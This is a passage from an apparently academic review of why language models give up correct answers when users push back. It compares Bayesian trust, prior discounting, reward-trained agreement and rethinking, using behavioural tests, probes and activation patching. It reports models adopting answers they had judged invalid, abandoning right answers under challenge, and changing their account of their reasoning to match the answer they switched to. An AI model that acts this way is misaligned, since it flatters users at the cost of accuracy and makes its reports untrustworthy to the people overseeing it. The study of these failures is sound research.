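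A prior weight below 1 would have the same effect. Suppose the model multiplies its prior log-odds by 0.48 and then adds or subtracts 1.54, which corresponds to r = 0.82. Its confidence ends at 88.7 percent after agreement and 26.6 percent after opposition, the same values as in the table. On this account, any recommendation makes the model give less weight to its prior, which strengthens the effect of opposition and weakens that of agreement, and the model has no special sensitivity to criticism. The recommendation itself would have to cause this change in weight, since the model's average confidence hardly changed when the adviser's answer was "xx".

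The two explanations make different predictions for questions on which the model is nearly undecided. The model then has almost no earlier view to discount, so discounting predicts equal shifts whether the user agrees or disagrees, while special sensitivity to criticism predicts a larger shift when the user disagrees. The models that Guo and colleagues tested had prior weights near 1, so they showed no such asymmetry on the log-odds scale.

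The two responses would also be coherent if the adviser were more accurate when the model is right than when it is wrong, which is plausible for an adviser trained on the same data. An adviser who is right 92 percent of the time when the model is right and 65 percent of the time when it is wrong would justify both responses in the table, but would be right 85 percent of the time overall, not the stated 70 percent. If overall accuracy stays at 70 percent, shared mistakes make both agreement and disagreement less informative, so they cannot justify a drop larger than the one in the Bayesian benchmark.

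### Denial

A user can also rule out an answer without proposing another, as in "the answer is not C." Guo and colleagues tested such denials with the professor. The denial lowered the named option's log-odds by an average of 3.1 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B. When the professor endorsed the option, its log-odds rose by 3.86 and 3.42, which correspond to reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.91 on a four-option question.

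To predict the response to a denial from these values, we need the probability that the professor says "not X" when X is right, and the probability that the professor says it when X is wrong:

$$L_{\text{not }X}=\ln\frac{P(\text{“not }X\text{”}\mid X\text{ is right})}{P(\text{“not }X\text{”}\mid X\text{ is wrong})}$$

The fitted r does not determine these two probabilities, because it describes how often the professor names the right answer. Suppose that the professor has settled on one answer and rejects any other option that comes up. If X is right, the professor rejects it only by mistake, with probability 1 − r. If X is wrong, the professor rejects it unless it happens to be their own mistaken choice, which has probability (1 − r)/3. The shift is then

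$$L_{\text{not }X}=\ln\frac{1-r}{1-(1-r)/3}=\ln\frac{3(1-r)}{2+r}$$

The prediction stays the same if the professor picks one rejected option at random to mention, because that divides both probabilities by three. Other assumptions change the prediction. The professor might only have judged whether X is right, without choosing an answer, and make both kinds of mistake equally often. Or the professor might try to eliminate one wrong option and succeed as often as they would in naming the right answer. The table gives the prediction under each assumption, calculated from the models' responses to endorsements.

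| How the professor comes to say "not X" | Qwen, predicted | Gemma, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Has chosen an answer and rejects the others | −2.8 | −2.4 |
| Judges only whether X is right | −3.9 | −3.4 |
| Eliminates one option, with accuracy r | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Observed | −3.1 | −1.5 |

The third assumption is the least plausible, since ruling out a wrong option is easier than finding the right one. Even a blind guess rules out a wrong option three times out of four. Under the first assumption, Qwen's response to denials implies a reliability of 0.96, close to the 0.94 from endorsements. Gemma's response to denials implies 0.79, well below the 0.91 from endorsements.

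Qwen passes this test under a reasonable assumption, but Gemma does not. Comparing the models gives stronger evidence than either result alone. Both models respond almost equally to endorsements, so each assumption predicts shifts after denials that differ between the models by at most about 0.5. The observed shifts differ by 1.6, so no single assumption about how professors make denials can fit both models.

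The models moved somewhat further when the professor denied an option they favored than when the professor denied one they already doubted. As the option's prior probability rose from 0.2 to 0.8, Qwen's average shift became more negative by 0.64, and Gemma's went from −1.33 to −1.76. These changes correspond to prior weights of roughly 0.8, compared with 1.06 and 0.92 for the professor's endorsements. Guo and colleagues checked that noise in the shared control answers did not cause Gemma's trend. Kumaran and colleagues' results show a much stronger asymmetry in the same direction.

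A predictor that is always wrong also rules out every answer it gives, yet both models moved toward its answers, as noted earlier. They can move in the right direction when the prompt denies an answer directly, but not when they have to infer the denial from the description of the source.

### Repetition and order

When two reports are independent given the right answer, the probability of hearing both is the product of their separate probabilities. Their likelihood ratios therefore multiply, and their log-odds shifts add:

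$$x_2 = x_0 + L_1 + L_2$$

Here x₀ is the log-odds of the proposed answer before any message, and x₂ is its log-odds after two messages. The order of the messages makes no difference, because the sum is the same either way. If two people who are each right 80 percent of the time independently name B on a two-option question, the odds of B rise by a factor of 16.

A user's second report should move the model only to the extent that it is new evidence. If a user would repeat "it's B" whether or not B was right, the repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not move the model. Real repeats may fall between this case and wholly new evidence. Suppose that, after the model has defended its answer, 90 percent of users who are right insist, as do 60 percent of those who are wrong. Insisting then multiplies the odds by 1.5, much less than the original claim did. A model that gives up its answer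 at the third "are you sure?" has treated the user's persistence as considerable evidence, and a researcher can ask whether real users' persistence justifies that.

Kawada and Kellis propose a different rule for models whose prior weight w is below 1. The model applies the discount again with each message, to whatever view the previous message left it with:

$$x_2 = w(w x_0 + L_1) + L_2 = w^2x_0 + wL_1 + L_2$$

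The original view now has weight w², and the first message has weight w. After n messages, the original view has weight wⁿ. The table compares this rule with Bayes' rule for a model that begins 95 percent sure of A and hears a series of independent people, each right 80 percent of the time, name B.

| People who have named B | Bayesian's probability of B | Probability of B if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
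| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 48% |
| 2 | 46% | 79% |
| 3 | 77% | 89% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 94% |

The discounting model changes its answer too soon, but it never becomes as certain as it should. Each new message reduces the weight of the earlier ones, so the log-odds cannot exceed L/(1 − w), which is 2.77 in this example, and ten independent witnesses raise the log-odds hardly more than five would.

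The order of the statements also affects the discounting model's answer. Suppose the model has w = 0.5 and starts by giving A and B equal probability. One person then says A and another says B, and each is right 80 percent of the time. Bayesian updating would leave B at 50 percent, but the discounting model gives B a probability of 67 percent if B came last and 33 percent if B came first.

Kawada and Kellis tested these predictions on 300 arithmetic problems for each of nine models. Messages from a user or a tool proposed answers, and two messages could propose the same number or different ones. The researchers compared the probabilities of the proposed answers after one message, after two messages in either order, and after the same tool message twice.

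If the same discount applies in every case, three measurements should give the same prior weight, w. The first is the response to one message. The second is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of two messages differs from the sum of their separate effects. It should equal (w − 1) times the first message's effect. The third is the change in the combined effect when the order of the messages is swapped, which should equal (w − 1) times the difference between their strengths. The table adds 1 to the reported slopes to convert them into prior weights, so a Bayesian would score 1 in every column.

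| Model | w from one message | w from the interaction | w from order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

All the departures from 1 are in the direction that Kawada and Kellis predicted. Across the nine models, two messages had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and the later message counted for more. But the sizes of the departures do not always fit a single discount per model. The two Llamas nearly fit one discount across all three measurements, apart from the larger model's interaction. Gemma 4 E4B should strongly favor the later message if its w is 0.28, but it barely does. Repeated discounting therefore describes these models better than Bayes' rule does, but it fails the same kind of coherence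 test in several of them.

The interaction is also the weakest evidence of the three. Kawada and Kellis calculate it by subtracting the first message's effect from the combined effect, then compare it with that same first effect. Quirks of wording in the one-message prompt, like shared sampling noise, can therefore make the interaction and the first message's effect seem related even without any discounting.

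Some of the shortfall could also be rational. When a user and a tool propose the same number, the user may be repeating the tool's output, so their agreement should count for less than the sum of two independent shifts. The order effect is harder to justify. A user who speaks after the tool may be correcting it, which would justify giving a later user more weight, but this reason doesn't apply when the tool comes second, because a tool does not correct the user.

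The models did better on exact repeats. When a tool message appeared twice, they mostly ignored the second copy, but they did respond to a second message that was different. The discounting rule as written treats a copy like any other message, so the models were closer to Bayes' rule than to the rule fitted to them. The repeated messages came from a tool, however, and a user who keeps insisting might affect the models differently.

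Longer conversations also give the model evidence about how reliable the user is, so r should change, but more slowly as the track record grows. Under a uniform prior, a user who was right on 8 of 10 questions has an estimated reliability of 0.75, and one more mistake lowers it to 0.69. For a user who was right on 80 of 100, one more mistake lowers the estimate by less than 0.01. *Same Answer, Different Future* found that models do not track this distinction well when they estimate how often a coin lands heads. Across nine open-weight models, a record of 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 new tosses, while a summary of the same tosses had the weight of 9 to 151. Two models could begin with the same r and respond very differently to the user's next mistake.

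### When consulting a source lowers accuracy

The tests so far compare one response with another. A further test is based on the accuracy of the final answers. A Bayesian who knows a source's reliability never expects to lose accuracy by consulting it, because they change their original answer only when what the source says makes another more probable. Whatever the source says, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be right as the original, so the average accuracy over everything the source might say cannot be lower than the accuracy without it. Kawada and Kellis take this result from a 1967 paper by I. J. Good.

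A model can lose accuracy by trusting the adviser in the earlier table too much. When this adviser, who is right 70 percent of the time, disagrees with a Bayesian who is 75 percent confident, the Bayesian keeps its answer and remains right 75 percent of the time. If the model's confidence in its answer instead falls to 27 percent, it switches, so it follows the adviser every time and its accuracy drops to 70 percent. If the adviser were right 90 percent of the time, a Bayesian would also follow the adviser every time, and its accuracy would rise to 90 percent.

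Kawada and Kellis turn this into a measurement that needs no estimate of r. Let G be a model's accuracy without a proposed answer, P₊ its accuracy after a correct proposal, and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. If the source's actual reliability is t, the model's accuracy when it consults the source is tP₊ + (1 − t)P₋. Setting this equal to G gives the reliability frontier, the value of t at which the source neither helps nor harms:

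$$\bar t=\frac{G-P_-}{P_+-P_-}$$

Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time unaided, 95 percent after a source proposes a correct answer and 30 percent after it proposes a wrong one. The source improves the model's accuracy if the source is right more than 46 percent of the time, which is the frontier. This assumes that the model responds the same way however reliable the source is, which is reasonable if nothing in the prompt reveals the source's reliability.

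When correct proposals lead to higher accuracy than wrong ones, a frontier above 1 means that even a correct proposal makes the model less accurate than it was unaided. Consulting the source then lowers accuracy for every value of t from 0 to 1, including the reliability that the model attributes to the source. A Bayesian with calibrated confidence and a correct view of the source's mistakes cannot lose accuracy when it is right about the source's reliability, so no value of r can justify this behavior.

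A frontier below 0 means that even a wrong proposal raises accuracy. Kawada and Kellis count this as a departure from Bayesian use too, but that conclusion also assumes that mistakes are evenly spread. If they are, and the source is better than chance, a wrong proposal makes only itself more probable. A Bayesian can then either adopt it or keep its earlier answer, and neither corrects a mistake. But if mistakes tend to fall close to the truth, a wrong proposal is a useful clue. For example, someone who cannot work out 4 × 28 + 15 and hears 128 has good reason to consider 127.

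Kawada and Kellis estimated the frontier for wrong proposals of this kind, near misses in arithmetic. On problems that the models solved about 10 percent of the time, the frontier was below 0 in eight of the nine models. On problems the models almost never solved unaided, a near miss raised the share of correct answers from 0.4 to 15.6 percent. The negative values could therefore mean that the models were sensibly using the near miss as a clue.

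The high values are better evidence of a failure. In five models, the frontier rose above 1 on problems they were good at, though only barely in Llama 3.1 70B. For Gemma 4 31B, the frontier passed 1 on problems Gemma solved at least 56 percent of the time, and peaked at 1.48. With a source that is right 80 percent of the time, Gemma's accuracy fell by up to 26 percentage points compared with working alone. These figures come from curves fitted to the data, without intervals on the frontier, so the exact crossing points are uncertain.

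The models still gained from such a source on average. On problems spread evenly over the middle range of difficulty, they lost at most 9.5 points by always consulting a source with 80 percent accuracy instead of consulting it only when it helped, and 18 to 35 points by never consulting it.

A model can have a frontier between 0 and 1 and still use its source badly. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of two-option questions, is 90 percent confident in each answer and knows that the source is right 80 percent of the time. If it gives its prior a weight of 0.5, it switches whenever the source disagrees, and its accuracy falls to 80 percent. Its frontier is 0.90, which is within the permitted range. A researcher can see that the model defers to a source it should have overruled only by comparing the frontier with the source's reliability of 0.80.

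## What a failure of the single value says about the mechanism

When no single reliability value fits a model's behavior, how the fitted values vary gives some indication of the process behind the switching. The table compares five candidate processes. In each row, the model is calibrated, the question has two options, and the user names the option the model did not choose.

| Process | r at 60% confidence | r at 95% confidence | If the stated reliability rises | Further sign |
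|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to the user 40% of the time, whatever it believes | 0.73 | 0.93 | No change | Switching never falls below 40% |
| Gives its earlier view half weight | 0.83 | 0.95 | r rises | Agreement can make a confident model less confident |
| Has been rewarded for agreeing | 0.80 | 0.80 | No change | Still shifts when the source is said to be guessing |
| Works the question out again | 0.56 | 0.90 | No change | Wrong answers change more often than right ones held with equal confidence |
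| Weighs the user's testimony | 0.80 | 0.80 | r rises | No shift when the source is said to be guessing |

The values of r come from the two-option formula, for a model that answers in proportion to its beliefs. The second row uses a prior weight of 0.5 and a shift of 1.39, and the third uses a reward worth 1.39. In the fourth, the second attempt is right 70 percent of the time, whatever the first answer was. Three of the five processes make r rise with confidence, so observing a rise rules out only the other two. A constant r doesn't identify the process either, because both a reward for agreeing and weighing the user's testimony can produce it.

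### Yielding at random or discounting the prior

A model that yields 40 percent of the time and otherwise ignores the user switches on 64 percent of the answers it held with 60 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, it still switches on 43 percent. The model initially gave the user's answer a much lower probability in the second case, so only a much more reliable user could justify switching that often. The inferred reliability r therefore rises from 0.73 to 0.93, even though the model's tendency to yield never changes.

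Discounting produces nearly the same rise. The two processes differ when the model is almost certain, because under discounting the switching rate can fall toward zero. They also predict opposite effects when the user agrees with the model. Suppose the model is 99 percent sure of A and the user says A. The yielding model's confidence rises to 99.4 percent. The discounting model first halves its log-odds and then adds 1.39, so its confidence falls to 97.5 percent. No value of r above one half could explain a loss of confidence after the user agrees.

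Existing measurements favor discounting over yielding for the models that Kawada and Kellis tested. If those models yielded at random, the log-odds after the message would level off as the user's answer became less probable, but Kawada and Kellis found an almost straight line. Mytsyk and colleagues describe sycophancy as a mixture of following the user and answering honestly, but they assume this for their proofs and do not infer it from data.

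### What a reward does to the measured shift

The earlier formula for a reward, R/β, compares a model before and after training on the same prompt, with the hint present. An experimenter usually has only the trained model and compares its answers with and without the hint. Guo and colleagues connect these two comparisons with an exact identity for the measured shift:

$$\Delta=A+B-C$$

A, the initial response, is how much the hint moved the answer's log-odds before the reward training. B, the training update, is how much that training changed the log-odds with the hint present. C, the unhinted drift, is how much the training changed them without the hint.

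Suppose that before reward training an answer has log-odds of −2.0 without the hint and −1.5 with it, so A is 0.5. After training, the log-odds are −1.6 without the hint and 0.2 with it, so C is 0.4 and B is 1.7. The measured shift is then 1.8. On a two-option question, that implies a reliability of 0.86, while the shift of 0.5 before training implied only 0.62. Someone who can test only the trained model cannot divide the 1.8 into its parts.

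Guo and colleagues built the small synthetic network described earlier to observe all three parts. Each question was an eight-digit code that stood for a random four-step process, and the network's replies were short enough for the researchers to calculate every probability exactly. The reward training did not include unhinted questions, but the network's answers to them still drifted because it uses the same parameters with and without a hint.

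The reward made the network follow even the uninformative source, though less than the informative one. So a model can rank its sources correctly even when its response to one of them comes entirely from a reward. The network also passed the test of fit, since a description with one average shift per source and one susceptibility per question removed 92 to 95 percent of the error in predicting the network's answers, compared with 93 to 98 percent for the three language models. A good fit to a constant shift is therefore no evidence that a model weighs testimony.

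The identity does suggest a use for comparing sources. The drift C is the same for every source because the unhinted prompt is the same. If training rewarded agreement with all sources equally and ran to its optimum, B is also the same, so the reward training leaves the difference between two sources' shifts unchanged. Such a reward would raise the shift by the same amount at every stated accuracy, so it would not make the shift less responsive to that accuracy. In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the shifts were positive at chance and rose far too little with stated accuracy. A uniform reward could explain the positive shifts at chance but not the weak response to accuracy, which would need another cause, such as a failure to use percentages that predates the reward training. This argument is weaker if training stopped early, since B may then vary between sources.

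Guo and colleagues also ran a version in which the network's initial response to hints varied from question to question. The two sources' shifts correlated at 0.91 across questions, and removing the drift lowered this only to 0.87. In the version described earlier, where the initial response was the same for every question, removing the drift cut the correlation far more. Shared susceptibility can therefore come from either the initial response or the drift.

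Retraining a real model shows that rewards affect how often it changes its answers, but not what they change inside the model. Mytsyk and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers directly reduced the rate of changed answers about as much as the reward described earlier, which needs no answer key. Two related rewards that gave nothing extra for rarer answers did not reduce it. The researchers conjecture that this difference explains the effect, but they tested only four such rewards on one dataset. A reward for correctness could work by removing an incentive to agree. It could also teach the model that the users in its training questions are often wrong, which would be a change in trust.

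### Working the question out again

A model that rethinks a question after a challenge may change its answer for reasons that have little to do with the user. If its second attempt is right 70 percent of the time on two-option questions, it abandons 30 percent of its right answers and corrects 70 percent of its wrong ones. By contrast, if a model only weighs the user's objection and its confidence reflects everything it knows, it switches equally often on right and wrong answers that it held with the same confidence.

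*Room to Reconsider* provides evidence of rethinking by varying the length limit on the model's reply to a bare challenge. The table gives results on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The short limit was 96 tokens for the Qwen models and 256 for OLMo-2.

| Model and questions | Right answers abandoned, short limit | Right answers abandoned, 1,024 tokens | Wrong answers corrected, short limit | Wrong answers corrected, 1,024 tokens |
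|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 8.4% | 13.6% | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 13.0% | 12.6% | 21.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 3.6% | 3.6% | 21.3% | 49.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 16.9% | 19.7% | 27.3% | 33.7% |

Simply comparing right and wrong answers would exaggerate the role of rethinking, because models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and any Bayesian gives up uncertain answers more readily. Comparing the two limits avoids this problem because the questions and the user's words are the same at both, and the first answers are almost identical. So neither confidence nor trust in the user can explain why Qwen3 4B corrects 43 percent of its mistakes at one limit and 12 percent at the other. The objection also gave no hint about which option was right. If the model had abandoned every wrong answer and chosen at random among the other three options, it would have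 corrected only a third of its mistakes.

Internal evidence supports the same conclusion. *Room to Reconsider* trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which of its wrong answers the model would correct. With short replies, the same probe could also predict which *right* answers the model would abandon, and it improved on predictions from confidence alone in all three models tested. With long replies, it added nothing. The activations came from before the reply, so they were the same in both cases. This suggests that a model with little room to reason has one general tendency to change its answer, while with more room, whether it does so depends on the reasoning.

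Attempts to control the behavior fit this account of short replies. In Qwen3 4B, adding a "keep the answer" direction to the activations cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1 percent to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. In this test the model had to answer without reasoning, so the result may not carry over to full replies.

Rethinking does not explain every switch. In every row of the table, longer replies either failed to reduce the share of right answers abandoned or reduced it by no more than half a point. Writing a reply may even cause some capitulations. OLMo-2 never changed its answer when it had to answer at once, but abandoned 19.7 percent of its right answers when it could reply at length. It opened 80 percent of its long replies with a concession such as an apology, so most concessions did not lead to a change of answer.

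The two rates also determine whether challenges improve accuracy. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, challenges raise its accuracy when its initial accuracy is below c/(c + k). For OLMo-2 on ARC, that threshold was 74.2 percent and the initial accuracy was 76.6 percent, so its estimated accuracy fell slightly, though the interval for the change also included an improvement.

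### Judging an answer invalid and adopting it anyway

On the logic problems described earlier, Kawada and Kellis found that the models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the assignments they had judged invalid. So models don't always use what they can work out when they decide whether to accept a proposed answer.

The judgments and the adoptions took place in separate conversations, so this does not show models contradicting a verdict they could see. Most of the models could do at least part of the checking, though the high rejection rates alone don't establish this, because a model that calls everything invalid would also produce them. When the models judged single clauses, some satisfied and some not, eleven of the twelve had a balanced accuracy of at least 67 percent, where 50 is chance. The twelfth, Llama 3.1 8B, was close to chance.

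A similar gap appeared on science problems. In 18 combinations of model and problem type where the checks were informative, models adopted between 42 and 99 percent of the wrong answers they had judged invalid, and the rate was above 80 percent in 13 of those combinations. Models usually adopted answers at almost the same rate whether they had judged them valid or invalid. The exception was checking whether one DNA strand was the reverse complement of another, which only requires comparing them letter by letter. On that task, models were less likely to adopt answers they had correctly rejected.

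Kawada and Kellis call the influence of a model's own check on its answer "recruitment". On arithmetic, they measured it in log-odds, comparing proposals that a model had given similar prior support. When the user proposed a number, each additional unit of support for it from the model's separate judgment increased the model's shift toward it by 0.23 to 0.57 units. The increase would be 1 if the model made full use of an accurate, independent check. The models therefore made partial use of checking on arithmetic but almost none on logic.

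The meaning of r depends on which of the model's beliefs it is measured against. Suppose a model is 50 percent sure of an answer when it replies at once, but would be 1 percent sure after a minute of checking. If it adopts the answer because the user asserts it, r could be as low as 0.50 relative to its immediate belief, which looks like mild deference, but would have to be 0.99 relative to what it could have found out, which looks like extreme trust. The experiments suggest that models often don't check, since ten of the twelve wrote a median of at most 33 tokens on the science problems when they were allowed 4,096.

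### Where a proposed answer enters the computation

Other studies intervene on the model's internal computation instead of its prompt. A language model processes text in layers, and components in each layer called attention heads move information between positions in the text. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy its activations at one place from the first run into the second. If this restores the first run's answer, those activations carried information that caused the difference between the two answers.

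Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, applied this method to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used science questions that each model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after a user endorsed a wrong option. For comparison, they also swapped the letters of two options without stating an opinion, which legitimately changes the correct letter.

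In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, patching the last position of the prompt began to undo the effect of the user's opinion at about layer 12, but began to undo the letter swap only at layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. The opinion therefore reached the last position before the model had retrieved an answer, and it biased the retrieval. This counts against the idea that the model settles on the right answer and then replaces it to please the user. But it does not show whether the model trusts the user or has a trained habit of agreeing, since either could bias the retrieval.

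A small set of attention heads carried the user's opinion in Llama. Disabling them removed most of the deference and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important heads in Llama were the same when the user gave the opinion after the model's first answer, and when the questions had no listed options. Eight were also the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, so the heads do more than copy a word from the prompt.

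Only four of the ten most important heads were the same for bare challenges, in which the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Some of the others encoded the model's original answer after the challenge, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. This small overlap could explain why, in Huang and Zhang's experiments, a model's response to contrary opinions did not predict its response to polite challenges. If the two kinds of message act through largely separate components, training could strengthen one response without the other, and the two responses would not have to imply the same r. This explanation is tentative because Chen and colleagues tested much smaller models, which had to answer immediately.

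Kawada and Kellis traced how proposed numbers affect answers to arithmetic problems in the same Llama model. Early in the network, the outcome depended mainly on activations at the proposed number's position. By about 79 percent of the way through (81 percent in Qwen3 8B), activations at the answer's position mattered more. Both depths are later than layer 12, where Chen and colleagues found that the opinion first affects the last position. But Kawada and Kellis measured where the answer's position becomes more important than the number's, rather than where an effect first appears.

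The proposed number gained much more than the correct one lost. In Llama, the proposed number's rank rose nine times as much, on a log scale, as the correct answer's rank changed. When Kawada and Kellis blocked attention to the proposed number, its probability returned almost to the level it had without a proposal. A low prior weight therefore does not mean that the model has lost its earlier preferences.

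The same experiments give a reason to distrust a model's account of why it changed its answer. Researchers divided Llama's internal state into a part associated with words the model could say and a remainder, then separately replaced each part with the corresponding part from a run in which the model had rejected the proposed number. Before any replacement, the model had adopted that number on 28 of 60 problems. Replacing the part associated with words left the count at 28, while replacing the remainder reduced it to zero. When asked before answering, the model called the number correct on 58 problems in every condition, but when asked afterward, it changed its judgment to match its new answer. The separation between the two parts depends on the method used to divide the state. With a different method, the part that researchers could interpret accounted for 75 percent of the effect.

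Finding information inside a model also does not show that the model uses it. A model can reject a proposed number with the wrong last digit without redoing the sum, and a classifier could read from Llama's activations whether the last digit was right. But pushing the activations along the classifier's direction did not change Llama's answers. In Gemma 4 E4B, where the classifier was less accurate, the same intervention raised adoption from 37 to 53 percent. To show that a model weighs testimony, researchers would therefore have to find a representation of the user's reliability, change it, and observe the predicted change in the answers.

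### The case for ordinary in-context updating

Shapira and colleagues argue that deferring to a user's false claim is a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process by which models revise their answers using information in the conversation. On this view, the model treats the user's statement as evidence but gives it too much weight, and seeking approval plays a smaller part than it does in most accounts.

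The behavioral evidence comes mainly from four recent models. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often if the prompt presented it as trustworthy. The user's false claim had about the same effect whether or not the prompt said that the user would never see the answer. If a model were agreeing to win the user's approval, that statement should have reduced the effect.

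Models that deferred more to users also deferred more to credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a credible source's 27 percent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The suggestion corrected a mistake in half of the questions, so resisting it was not always better. System prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also made models less responsive to other sources.

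Shapira and colleagues then tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B use the same weights to defer to users and to other sources. In each model, they set to zero 1,000 of the billions of weights, chosen because removing them was expected to reduce deference to users. The models did defer less to users, but they also responded less to experts, reference works and tools, even when these would have corrected a mistake. Their performance on unrelated tasks and their ability to learn new labels from examples in the prompt barely changed. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from outside sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 percent, so the overlap between users and outside sources is substantial but far from complete.

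This evidence makes it unlikely that deference depends only on a desire to please the user, but it is weaker evidence that models weigh testimony. A reward for adopting any suggested answer, like the one in Guo and colleagues' synthetic experiment, would increase deference to users and outside sources alike, possibly through the same weights. This habit could also persist when the user cannot see the answer, because it was learned in training and doesn't require the model to expect a reward now. The prompts in both audience conditions also stated that the model's score depended only on factual correctness, which may have suppressed any attempt to please the user.

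There is also evidence of an effect specific to the user. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. *BASIL* found the same difference. Some of this difference could be justified, because the user may know more than the third party, but neither study measured how much of it is.

In-context updating could therefore describe most of the response even if the updating isn't Bayesian. Shapira and colleagues' account allows a model to have one reliability value that is too high, or several that contradict each other, and the two cases would need different remedies. Lowering a single value that is too high would make the model resist weak claims while still accepting strong ones. If the model barely distinguishes between strong and weak claims, lowering its overall response would also make it reject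 useful corrections, as happened when the researchers removed weights. The account covers only factual questions, since they found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces flattery or excessive validation of a user's moral views.

### Coherent trust that looks incoherent

Some failures of a single r come from averaging over conversations. Suppose a model follows Bayes' rule in every conversation, but in half of them it treats the user as right 95 percent of the time and in the other half as guessing. Overall, it changes 66 percent of the answers it held with 60 percent confidence and 28 percent of those it held with 95 percent confidence. The fitted r rises from 0.75 for the first group to 0.88 for the second, so the model appears to discount its earlier view.

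A Bayesian who is unsure in every conversation whether the user is an expert or a guesser has a constant r of 0.725, as in the earlier example. This Bayesian averages over the two possibilities before updating. The inconsistent model instead updates as if the user were definitely one or the other, and the researcher averages the results afterward.

An extreme version of this mixture produces the same average switching rates as random yielding. If a model trusts the user completely in 40 percent of conversations and not at all in the rest, its average rates are those in the first row of the table. Real models may behave similarly, since GPT-5.6 Terra's reliability estimates in Arnold and colleagues' game mostly alternated between no trust and complete trust. A curve of average switching against confidence could not show whether such a model was yielding at random or trusting the user fully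 in some conversations.

To separate them, a researcher could dispute two of the model's answers in the same conversation. Suppose the model has 95 percent confidence in each. It will give up both about 40 percent of the time if it decides how much to trust the user once per conversation, but only about 18 percent of the time if it decides separately for each answer. The researcher should randomize the order of the two answers and check whether an earlier change of answer by itself makes the model more likely to change the next one.
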